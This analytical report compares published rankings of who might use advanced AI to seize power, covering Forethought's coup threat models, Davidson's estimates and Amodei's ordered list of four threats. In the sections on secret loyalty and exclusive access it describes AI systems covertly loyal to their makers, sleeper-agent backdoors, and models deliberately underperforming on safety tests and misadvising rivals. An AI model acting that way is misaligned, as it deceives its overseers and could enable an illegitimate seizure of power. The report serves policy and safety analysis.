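# Who Might Misuse Advanced AI to Take Power: Published Rankings and How They Weigh Risk Factors

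## What it means to rank who might misuse AI for power

AI-enabled power concentration is a large shift, made possible by AI, of economic, political or military control to a few people or organisations. Researchers, company heads and policy institutes have published many conflicting judgements about who is most likely to cause it deliberately. In April 2025 Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, named leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first and AI companies last in a list of four threats in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

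Some of this conflict comes from the choice of units. Forethought's researchers name offices, while Amodei names states and an industry. China's head of state also leads the CCP, so he can appear near the top of both lists. But the head of an American AI company is among the people Forethought's researchers worry about most and in the group Amodei worries about least. Readers need to know what each author counts as power concentration and what each is ranking before they can judge who is right about company heads.

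### What counts as power concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They say power concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

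Acquisition can come through better AI models. One company or country might gain these slowly, quickly through an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI systems build better AI systems), or suddenly by hacking or seizing someone else's. Acquisition can also come through hardware. Stead and Hobbs note that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. An actor can also combine ordinary access to AI with something its rivals lack, such as a secret police force. Disempowerment may be political, economic or military, or may work through control of what people know and believe. Entrenchment covers the ways a regime could escape what has ended past regimes, such as palace coups, foreign rivals and the death of the leader.

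Different actors start at different points along this path. An AI company is well placed to acquire power but has no police force to help it disempower anyone. An autocratic government has already disempowered its citizens, and AI would mainly help it make that permanent. In an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that an AI-enabled coup in China might just cement the existing system. So an author who counts only new seizures of power has a reason to rank the CCP lower than one who also counts the entrenchment of existing power, even if they agree on all the facts about China.

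It also matters how much power someone must hold to count. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reserves that term for a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a successful coup in Washington would be only a step towards extreme power concentration, since no single government makes all those decisions today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) separately from AI takeover, in which the systems seize power for themselves. Rankings of who might misuse AI concern human takeover, and mostly assume that the AI does what its operators want.

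### Explicit and implied rankings

An explicit ranking, such as Amodei's list, is a published statement that orders actors by the likelihood or severity of the threat they pose. Explicit rankings are rare. More often the ranking is implied, and readers have to infer the order from what an author warns about, recommends or depicts. For example, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology firms, writes in its *2025 Landscape Report* (2025) that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Readers can reasonably infer that the institute would rank Big Tech first, although the sentence doesn't compare Big Tech with any other actor.

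This kind of inference can go wrong. 80,000 Hours staff illustrate their concern with an invented story in which executives of two American firms, Apex and Paradox, end up steering US policy by 2035 through the AI systems that advise the government. The story is weak evidence that they fear company executives most, or of any other ranking, because they say they have no real actors in mind and their surrounding argument treats both AI companies and governments as actors that might misuse AI for power.

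Most reasons authors give for a ranking are risk factors, which are features of an actor or its situation that make misuse more likely or more harmful. These factors can be grouped into means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the actor could use, such as frontier models, compute, money and soldiers. Motive is the wish for more power, which authors tend to infer from past conduct. Opportunity is a position in which nobody can easily stop the actor, such as an office with weak checks on it. Authors often agree that a factor is present but disagree about its weight, or how much it counts in the overall judgement.

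### Four things a ranking may order

A list of threats can rank actors by how likely they are to try to seize power, how likely they are to succeed if they try, how bad success would be, or how much effort others should spend on preventing it. If *A* is the chance of an attempt and *S* the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of a seizure is *A* × *S*, and multiplying by the harm *H* gives the expected harm, *A* × *S* × *H*. Priority for prevention also depends on how much harm a given effort would avert and how many people are already working on it. Davidson told AXRP that he considers AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but ahead of it at the margin once he accounts for how neglected they are.

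In the same interview, he ranks countries differently by likelihood than by severity or priority. He considers China and Russia to be at very large risk of an executive coup, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office, because their rulers have already completed at least half the steps. He puts the risk in the United States at 10%. But he leans towards ranking the United States first on severity, because Americans would lose a working system of checks and balances, and a dictator in Washington with a lead in AI might go on to dominate other countries. He thinks a United States with many centres of power would be unlikely to do that. He also gives the United States priority, calling it "the most important case" and prevention in the autocracies "a bit hopeless".

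Two people who accepted all of those judgements could still publish opposite lists, and seem to disagree, because one ranked by likelihood and the other by priority. Severity alone is also hard to rank, because it depends on what an author cares about. Davidson observes that a coup in a weak country hardly counts for an author who cares mainly about who controls the very long-term future, but is a disaster for one who cares about the people living there.

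The 10% is one of the few numbers anyone has put on these questions, and Davidson calls it "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligence and that their chief executives will use it to gain some influence. He is less sure that any of them would take an egregious step, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to its maker, or that the plan would then work. He suggests about 40% for each of these two uncertain steps, which multiply to 16%, and treats this as roughly in line with his 10%. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a head of state could also do it. If the company and head of state routes each had a 16% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29%. Because the same reasoning supports a figure about three times his original 10%, the estimate is a weak basis for comparing actors.

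### Why AI changes the question

Authors in this field single out AI because ambitious rulers and rich companies have always needed other people. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that company leaders depend similarly on boards and senior executives. Big projects also need many workers. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. All of these people can refuse to cooperate. A researcher at EuroSafeAI, in a LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration*, describes the friction this creates when soldiers decline to shoot and officials stall.

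The need for cooperation restrains a leader well before anyone disobeys. Davidson argues that a president who wants to dismantle the checks on his office has to give his supporters a justification they can believe, so he cannot be completely brazen. In the United States he would also face armed forces whose members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Amodei similarly argues that a dictatorship can only be as cruel as the people who carry out its orders are willing to be.

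AI could remove this restraint by doing the work itself. A head of state could replace reluctant officials with systems that follow his instructions. Military robots could replace soldiers, and Davidson thinks that under current law it might be entirely legal to program them to obey the commander-in-chief. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to question.

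The public would lose leverage along with the officials. Governments have a self-interest in keeping citizens healthy and content, since citizens work, pay taxes and can rebel. 80,000 Hours argue that if AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would no longer put pressure on governments. Stead and Hobbs call this mechanism "human redundancy", and they use "unitary leadership" for a leader breaking free of the ruling coalition.

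A plotter would not have to automate everything, because coups have never required most of an army. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the soldiers can be enough if they take the key buildings and the radio station and convince the rest that everyone else has already accepted the new leader. Political scientists model this as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. Davidson argues that if a tenth of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the plotter would likewise win. That conclusion depends on how the nine-tenths are designed to behave, which armed forces have yet to decide.

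AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, and in a UK government study they were more persuasive than expert canvassers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in 2026, was good enough at attacking software to threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

There are serious reasons to doubt that AI labour will free anyone from needing other people. Davidson himself expects a future military to run on hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs, and he thinks it may be too hard for one small group to gain control of them all. 80,000 Hours lists other possibilities: capabilities may level off, no developer may gain a lasting lead, existing institutions may respond in time, and a would-be dictator may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on him. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*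 replies that no decisive lead is necessary, because automation reduces the leverage of workers and soldiers even where several rivals have equally good AI.

That reply works better for some actors than for others. Davidson's doubts apply most to a company that would have to plant hidden control in systems the armed forces inspect. They apply much less to a ruler who already commands an army and can automate it openly, unit by unit. Many of these authors accept the argument from cooperation, but it does not by itself determine which actor to rank first.

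### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet seized a state with advanced AI, so there are no past cases to count. Authors rely on other kinds of evidence:

- Threat models, which set out step by step how an actor could succeed, as Davidson and his colleagues do for coups.
- Stated judgement, such as Amodei's list or Davidson's 10%.
- Strategy papers, whose authors show which opponent they fear by the defences they recommend.
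- Scenarios, invented histories like the one about Apex and Paradox.
- Studies of existing power, including attempts to measure it such as that of Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*.
- Surveys: Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that almost 70% of the foreign policy experts expect frontier AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035.
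- Events, such as the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot.

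## Threat models of AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group using advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how one could happen. It considers systems much more capable than those of 2025, ones that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that a company could run as millions or billions of copies by 2030.

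More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without AI. Davidson sorts coups into executive coups and military coups, in which officers take power by force. He thinks AI could also enable corporate coups, led by the head of an AI company. All of these plotters need other people to help them, or at least to stay out of the way. Forethought's researchers describe three risk factors that would reduce this need: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. They don't rank the plotters, but each factor helps some of them more than others.

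### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty when it openly puts the orders of one person or a small group ahead of the law. Forethought's researchers don't expect this by default, because many people would push for military and government AI to follow the law. They worry about cases where a powerful leader pushes for AI that obeys them instead.

In one example, a country in a standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order, so they could be used in a coup even if nobody was planning one when they were built.

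Singular loyalty favours heads of state and generals because they already have the authority to give orders. A president can openly demand obedient machines and describe this as the normal chain of command. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that autonomous drones have never checked whether an order was legal, so a president would only have to insist that the existing practice continue. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, even if it turned out to be legal. The plan is also simple enough that a president wouldn't need better AI than anyone else has.

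The same thing could happen in civilian government, where Forethought's researchers worry most about offices that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws only against his opponents.

In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson points to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which met resistance when it tried to dismiss federal workers, partly because the state still had to function. He thinks such dismissals would be much easier if loyal AI could do the workers' jobs. The interview is also available as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

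*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that rulers both need and fear their armed forces. AI makes the state more capable, but it also makes the ruler dependent on the companies that supply the AI. A president who replaces his soldiers with robots no longer has to fear a mutiny, but he has to trust a supplier whose product he probably can't inspect. Singular loyalty therefore favours heads of state only if they can be sure whom the machines really obey.

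### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while covertly serving someone else. Forethought's researchers think government officials, senior employees or foreign adversaries could be responsible for such a system, but they consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. Those leaders control how new systems are made. They also have more need for secrecy, because a chief executive cannot publicly claim the right to command an army.

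In Davidson's main scenario on Cognitive Revolution, AI systems do all of a company's research. The chief executive expects the government to take control of the technology soon and fears that officials will use it unethically. He therefore has his AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually these systems design or run military equipment, which lets him order a coup, even though he may have wanted only a veto over what he saw as misuse.

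So far there is only weak evidence that anyone could give an AI system a secret loyalty. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers harmful behaviour, and Davidson treats them as a basic proof of concept. In 2025 Forethought's researchers thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier once AI does the research, because fewer people will be around to notice. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking. But the researchers accept that detection will improve too, so how hard a secret loyalty is to hide will depend a lot on how far ahead the leading company is.

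A plotter also risks being caught much later. Davidson told AXRP that someone might test an old copy of a system five years on, with a better method, and discover what the company had done. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't run this risk, and Davidson sees this difference as the main reason to think an executive coup more likely than a corporate one. But AI companies have the best AI by default, and he doesn't say which consideration matters more.

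Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another deterrent. If an AI system can hide its loyalty to its maker from everyone else, it might also be able to hide its own goals from its maker. Filan argued that a chief executive who is 95% sure the system is on his side still faces a one in 20 chance of handing the world to the AI, which is a bad bet for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company about to release a system has already accepted some risk of this kind, and that making the system loyal to its maker needn't add much to that risk. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread his AI through the armed forces faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control might stop him.

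Filan's deterrent, the danger of AI takeover, is a strong reason not to attempt a coup, but only for people who believe in that danger. A company head who thinks the idea is silly would not be deterred.

### Exclusive access

Both kinds of loyalty matter most after armies and governments have adopted AI. Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities, could help a plotter before then. Davidson imagines leaders of an AI project using 1% of its compute to ask millions of superhuman systems how best to take power.

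Forethought's researchers expect fewer projects to remain at the frontier. Davidson says spending on AI development has been roughly tripling each year and will become too expensive for most companies to sustain. The first project to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of a rival that was only three months behind, and a government might merge its country's projects into one. The researchers also expect fewer people within each project to have full access to its models as the models become more dangerous and AI replaces the staff who now need to use them. A chief executive could cite productivity to exempt himself from the limits on access, and a head of state could cite national security.

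Exclusive access to advanced AI favours both company leaders and heads of state. A company leader has it by default, whereas a head of state has to intervene in the company's work to get it. But a head of state can do more with it, because he could use the powers of his office to act on superhuman advice about elections, propaganda and legal loopholes. A company leader would at some point need force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company has used AI to build a huge industrial base, and when the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders his robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones.

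Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He told AXRP that a president's most obvious use for it would be working out how to get loyal AI installed. He said that secretly building new weapons and using them directly would be possible only if some "sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence are true.

He also points out that if many AI companies were equally good, or if open models matched the best, no one would have exclusive access and secret loyalties would be harder to get away with. But a president could still fill the army with machines that obey him. Close competition in AI therefore protects much better against company leaders than against heads of state.

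### How the three factors reinforce one another

A company leader might begin with AI workers that openly obey him, which is easier to arrange in a private firm than in an army. These workers could then build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, which human engineers would have refused to do. Exclusive access to stronger AI would help him hide these loyalties, because outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect them. A head of state with exclusive access could also ask his AI advisers how to get obedient systems past his opponents, and whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

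Secret loyalties can also create exclusive access. A secretly loyal system could do its best work for its hidden master, hold back when helping others, and give its master's rivals bad advice. It could also deliberately underperform in safety tests to hide its capabilities from everyone else. Dr Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project in one of the report's scenarios, benefits from all three risk factors.

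The factors tend to rise together, so treating them as independent would understate the risk. This is why Forethought's researchers are wary of a single national AI project. Nobody outside it would have the skill to audit it, it would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models, and it might supply all of the army's AI. They would centralise AI development only if other risks made it necessary. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a very carefully designed national project might improve on the situation in 2025, because so little constrained AI companies or the president's dealings with them. He would prefer several regulated projects to either.

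### Position and character

Forethought's researchers never rank the three groups they think might stage a coup (company leaders, heads of state and military officials). Davidson comes a little closer in his Cognitive Revolution interview, where he calls the companies and the executive branch the "key threat actors" in the United States and leaves out military officials. It's reasonable to infer that he would rank military officials third there.

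The researchers give far more weight to position and opportunity than to character. They identify potential coup leaders by office, and their safeguards would apply to whoever held it. They suggest that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do it. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could get around them. Similarly, Davidson says he would be very surprised if anyone were planning a coup now. He expects people to start by wanting to lead the most important project, then to want to stop others from interfering with it, and so on. A leader with no thought of a coup might also ask for obedient AI for everyday reasons.

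Forethought's researchers present this as a reason for hope, but it is weaker as a claim about history. Davidson's clearest example of an executive coup is Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez had led a failed military coup and gone to prison for it before voters elected him president in 1998. A ranking of Venezuelan politicians by office alone would have left out that coup attempt, which was the best available evidence of who might try to seize power.

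Davidson discusses character when he considers how bad a coup would be. He thinks rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, because ten people bring more moral views, have to compromise, and would be subject to slightly weaker selection for psychopaths. He also wants whoever is in charge to be competent and open to other people's ideas. He expects heads of AI companies to be more competent than heads of state, which is a reason to consider a corporate coup less bad.

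Past conduct also affects his view of likelihood, though none of the report's three risk factors covers it. As evidence that company heads will use AI to gain influence, he told AXRP that Elon Musk had changed the instructions for his company's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk likes. Part of his worry about the United States is that the president has been using sophisticated legal strategies to increase his own power.

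### Davidson's estimates

In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over the next 30 years, a figure he calls "very made up". He says that political trends without AI would justify only about 2%. He finds the next five years harder to judge, and sees a risk in that period only because AI might automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion.

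On AXRP, he reached 16% for the company route alone by giving two uncertain steps a 40% chance each. He is confident only that neither step is more than 50% likely. At 50% each the result would be 25%, and at 30% each it would be 9%. The 16% also assumes that a few companies will build superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain influence. If there were a 60% chance of that, the total would fall to just under 10%.

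He suggests adding the executive route to this but gives no number for it, so we can't tell from his figures whether he thinks a CEO or a president is more likely to stage a coup in the United States.

Davidson orders countries more clearly, ranking China and Russia first by likelihood and the United States first by importance. He considers the United States so important partly for economic reasons. It has about a quarter of the world economy, and about half of the world's income goes to workers as wages. Davidson argues that if American companies controlled the AI that replaced those workers, much of that income would go to the United States. In the extreme case, the country would keep its own 25% and gain half of everyone else's 75%, for a total of 62.5%. He thinks accelerating growth could then raise its share above 90%.

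A dictator in Washington could inherit all of this. Davidson also imagines the United States helping people it favours take power in other countries, either by selling those countries secretly loyal AI or by giving chosen politicians there exclusive access to superintelligence. If Xi Jinping used AI to make his rule permanent, Davidson would consider that a permanent loss for the world. In his scenario, the United States has stayed a democracy and either competes with China in a second Cold War or strikes deals with it.

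Davidson's argument depends on the United States staying ahead. He acknowledges that China leads in physical robots. If AI could replace only cognitive work, which he puts at 30% or more of the world economy, the same calculation could give the United States as little as 47.5%. Forethought's researchers likewise say that a coup matters most in the country at the frontier of AI, which they think is the United States now and could be China in future. If China took the lead, Davidson's reasoning would rank it first by both likelihood and importance.

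### Objections to the threat models

Mature democracies rarely have military coups. Davidson attributes this to the loyalty of human soldiers, a protection that automation could remove.

Even human soldiers are an imperfect protection against coups. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Chile's 1973 coup, in which the armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, the governing coalition had won 44% of the congressional vote, up from 36% in 1970. A long democratic record and growing support may not save a government whose army has turned against it, but one case doesn't show that such coups are common.

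Executive coups are a more realistic danger. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* reviews research finding that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups. Davidson cites Hungary and Venezuela as examples.

Corporate coups have much less precedent. Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor "banana republic", but told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country. He thinks this is because arms makers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because several suppliers would have to conspire. AI could change both conditions. For now, though, the case against company leaders rests almost entirely on a threat model, with little of the historical evidence that also supports the case against heads of state.

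Davidson recognises that the variety of AI systems in a future military is another obstacle to a corporate coup. Rulers have likewise long divided their armed forces so that no part can easily seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that the equivalent for AI works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Forethought's researchers also worry that if one company's AI designs most of the equipment, systems that look different may share the same weaknesses.

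They recommend that armies buy AI from several independent projects. Davidson thinks even two would help a lot, because each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties, and one company's AI could shut down a robot controlled by the other's. If armies do this, a corporate coup looks very difficult. Having several suppliers would do less to stop a president who openly persuaded all of them to make their machines obey him.

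Military automation may also be slow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and vice president of the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects competition to push armies towards fighting faster than humans can think, but over decades. AI may advance faster. Forethought's researchers note broad disagreement about when it will surpass human experts, but say that many researchers and industry leaders find five or ten years plausible. If AI surpasses human experts long before there are robot armies, plotters would have to rely on surveillance, propaganda, legal strategy and hacking, most of which are more useful to a head of state than to a company.

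Some readers of the report replied in 2025 that they feared hackers as much as leaders, since someone who broke into an AI company could impersonate a trusted insider or tamper with its models. The report mentions that foreign adversaries might do this but treats senior insiders as the bigger danger. Another reply was that leaders who took the warning seriously might install their own allies at AI companies. This is a problem for a theory based on opportunity, because a politician can describe taking control of an AI company as preventing a coup. Hadshar herself has since argued, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, that more gradual dynamics could be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs.

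### Claude Mythos Preview and exclusive access

The first prominent example of exclusive access came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Only Anthropic's staff, a small number of customers and the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it. The partners, which included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, were to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

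Project Glasswing is close to what Forethought's researchers had recommended a year earlier. They wanted the people who secure critical systems to get powerful hacking capabilities first, with several parties monitoring their use. A coup by hacking depends on attackers being ahead of defenders, and the project gave defenders a head start. Critics replied that it also let one private company decide whose systems were important enough to protect, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. Both points are right, since the restrictions that kept the model from criminals also left Anthropic in charge of who could use it.

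The size and duration of the advantage matter. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. But other companies, and eventually open models, were likely to catch up. The public waited about two months for a comparable model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

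The Mythos case supports one part of the threat model by showing that a company can, out of caution and without any wish for power, end up with a dangerous capability that few others have. That makes the opportunity more credible for company leaders in general, but tells us very little about whether they would use it. Forethought's researchers worry most about access narrowing to a few executives, but Anthropic's staff could use the model, and so could other large companies, including a direct competitor. A lead in hacking also falls far short of control of an army, since the coup by hacking in the report requires armed forces that have already replaced many of their soldiers with machines.

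## Dario Amodei's ordered list of four threats

In the third section of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks four kinds of actors who might use AI to seize power. "In order of severity", they are the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei also states his criteria, which few other authors do. He worries about entities that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression.

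Amodei's list assumes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a human. In a footnote, he explains why he worries about large actors seizing power but small actors committing bioterrorism. Someone with little power can cause mass destruction if it is hard enough to defend against, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he focuses on the strongest actors and those closest to AI.

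### The four tools

Amodei fears four uses of AI in particular. One is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Another is surveillance by an AI that can break into almost any computer, read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The third is propaganda from a personal AI agent that draws on years of knowledge about its user, which he expects to be far more powerful than anything on TikTok. The last is an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck" (after the statesman who unified Germany), that could work out how best to use the other three.

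Amodei thinks these tools tend to favour autocracies. He doesn't explain this at length, but the reason is clear for drones and surveillance. A list of disloyal citizens is most useful to someone who can arrest them, and a government can build armed drones without breaking the law. The argument is weaker for propaganda and strategic advice, because these mainly require a very good model and an audience, and AI companies have both.

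In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the list lacks imagination. He argues that if an AI could compromise any computer in the world, surveillance should be rather far down the list of worries. This affects the ranking because states have less of an advantage over companies as AI can do more without police or factories.

### The reasons for the order

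Amodei puts the CCP first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. The Chinese government has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. Since the United States has better access to AI, China's history of repression must be what puts the CCP first. Amodei says he is ranking by severity, but calling an outcome the default is a claim about likelihood.

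That claim treats the party as a single actor. Tom Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the CCP doesn't have absolute control over China, because it still needs the cooperation of soldiers and workers. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that the thousand or so most senior people in the party might oppose automation that left a handful of them in charge. Davidson agreed, and thinks they could resist if they knew whom the AI obeyed. That would be hard to find out in a secretive system, but the possibility of resistance still makes "default" sound too strong.

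Amodei ranks democracies second because of their access to AI and the power their governments already hold. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of soldiers as police. He worries that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around such safeguards, some of which are already eroding. For example, he thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. He still wants democracies to have AI weapons, but he compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

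The third group is non-democratic countries that host large data centres but have no company making frontier models. Their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running in them, but couldn't develop more advanced models themselves. Amodei ranks these countries below the democracies, even where they are more repressive, because their access to advanced AI is limited. North Korea isn't on the list because it has no significant AI industry. Amodei adds that these data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, and that they could help democracies compete with China.

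AI companies come last even though they have the best access to AI. No single criterion produces this order. Repression outweighs a modest American lead in AI at the top of the list, a large gap in access outweighs repression in the middle, and political power outweighs access at the bottom. Amodei never says how he weighs the three criteria, and a reader could accept all of them and still put the companies first.

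### Whether companies belong last

Amodei admits that it's awkward for him to judge AI companies. He notes that they own data centres, train frontier models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He argues that most of what a company would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. His main exception is that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

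Forethought's researchers think AI could supply the missing force, as in their scenario of a chief executive's drone army. Davidson, speaking to 80,000 Hours, calls this "self-built hard power". He compares it to the English longbow at Agincourt and to the British Empire, which grew from 1% of the world economy in 1500 to 8% in 1900. But in both cases a state used new technology against foreigners. Davidson accepts that it would be new for a group to develop such technology quickly enough to overthrow its own country's government.

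Amodei is right only if governments notice what a company is doing while they can still stop it. They must also be able to check the AI they buy for their armies, because a company could otherwise build secret loyalties into it and use the state's weapons instead of building its own. Enough people inside the company must also be able to object. Davidson said in his interview that hundreds of people then worked on a frontier model, but he also understood that staff at top companies could quite easily get a version without safeguards, which would follow even illegal instructions.

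For Davidson's fear to come true, AI would have to replace most of those people, and one company would have to pull well ahead of its rivals and the government. Both seem plausible, especially since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself.

Legitimacy is harder to replace. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a head of state who stages an executive coup already has it. A company's chief executive who took over a country would face officials, soldiers and foreign governments who had never accepted him as a ruler. Their acceptance would matter much less if machines did nearly all the work and the fighting, but a country would reach that point long after it bought its first military robots. Amodei's order therefore looks right while people still do most of a state's work, but gets harder to defend as machines replace them.

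A company might also gain legitimacy by capturing a state that already has it. Amodei gives two precedents in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when big business had great influence over politics, and the East India Company, which had its own army and came to rule much of India. In this later essay, he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI and wants checks on both, but he doesn't rank them. Capture could also begin legally. Axios, summarising the January essay, listed the danger that AI companies' money and power will tempt leaders to play down the risks. Capturing a state would look less suspicious than building a private drone army, which weakens the argument for ranking companies last.

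Although Amodei ranks AI companies last, he suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products to spread propaganda in their own favor. In February he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in his industry, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

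### Nuclear deterrence and countermeasures

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter someone who tried to conquer the world with AI, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks the stakes are too high to assume these things are impossible, though he doesn't claim to know that any of them are possible.

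Some of these possibilities are more threatening than others. Hacking the satellites would delay a warning, but submarines that survived the first strike could still retaliate. To be safe, an attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time, or stop their crews from firing, and be confident that it had worked. Being much smarter than the other side may not be enough, since the attacker would also need sensors and weapons across the oceans and couldn't rehearse the attack.

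Amodei's better reply doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough. A nuclear threat works against an attack that is obvious and terrible enough to justify a nuclear war. A country that slowly lost its independence to surveillance and propaganda might never face such an attack. He also isn't sure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons first even against a drone invasion, and an attacker might bet that it wouldn't.

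Deterrence also wouldn't protect people whose own government turns AI against them, which is the outcome Amodei thinks most likely in China. If it holds between states, it would restrain a dictator in Washington as well as one in Beijing. It would therefore make world conquest less likely for both of his top two threats, which gives little reason to swap them.

Amodei argues that defences such as friendly drones, better cybersecurity or some way to make people resistant to propaganda would work only if the defender had comparably powerful AI, so the balance of power in AI is what matters. He fears that this balance won't last, because an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a runaway one.

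This is a good argument for keeping the lead away from the CCP, but it doesn't fit his ranking well. By his own account, the United States is ahead, and China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers. If a runaway lead is the main danger, an American company is the actor most likely to get one, or the American government if it takes control of that company. The CCP belongs first only if it catches up, or if it would use a lead so much worse that this outweighs its lower chance of getting one.

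Amodei's last argument against relying on a balance of power is more convincing. Even if several great powers had equally good AI, each could still use it to crush its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens would have no powerful AI to resist with. This supports ranking autocracies as a greater threat than companies, because competition restrains companies much more.

### Repression at home and threats abroad

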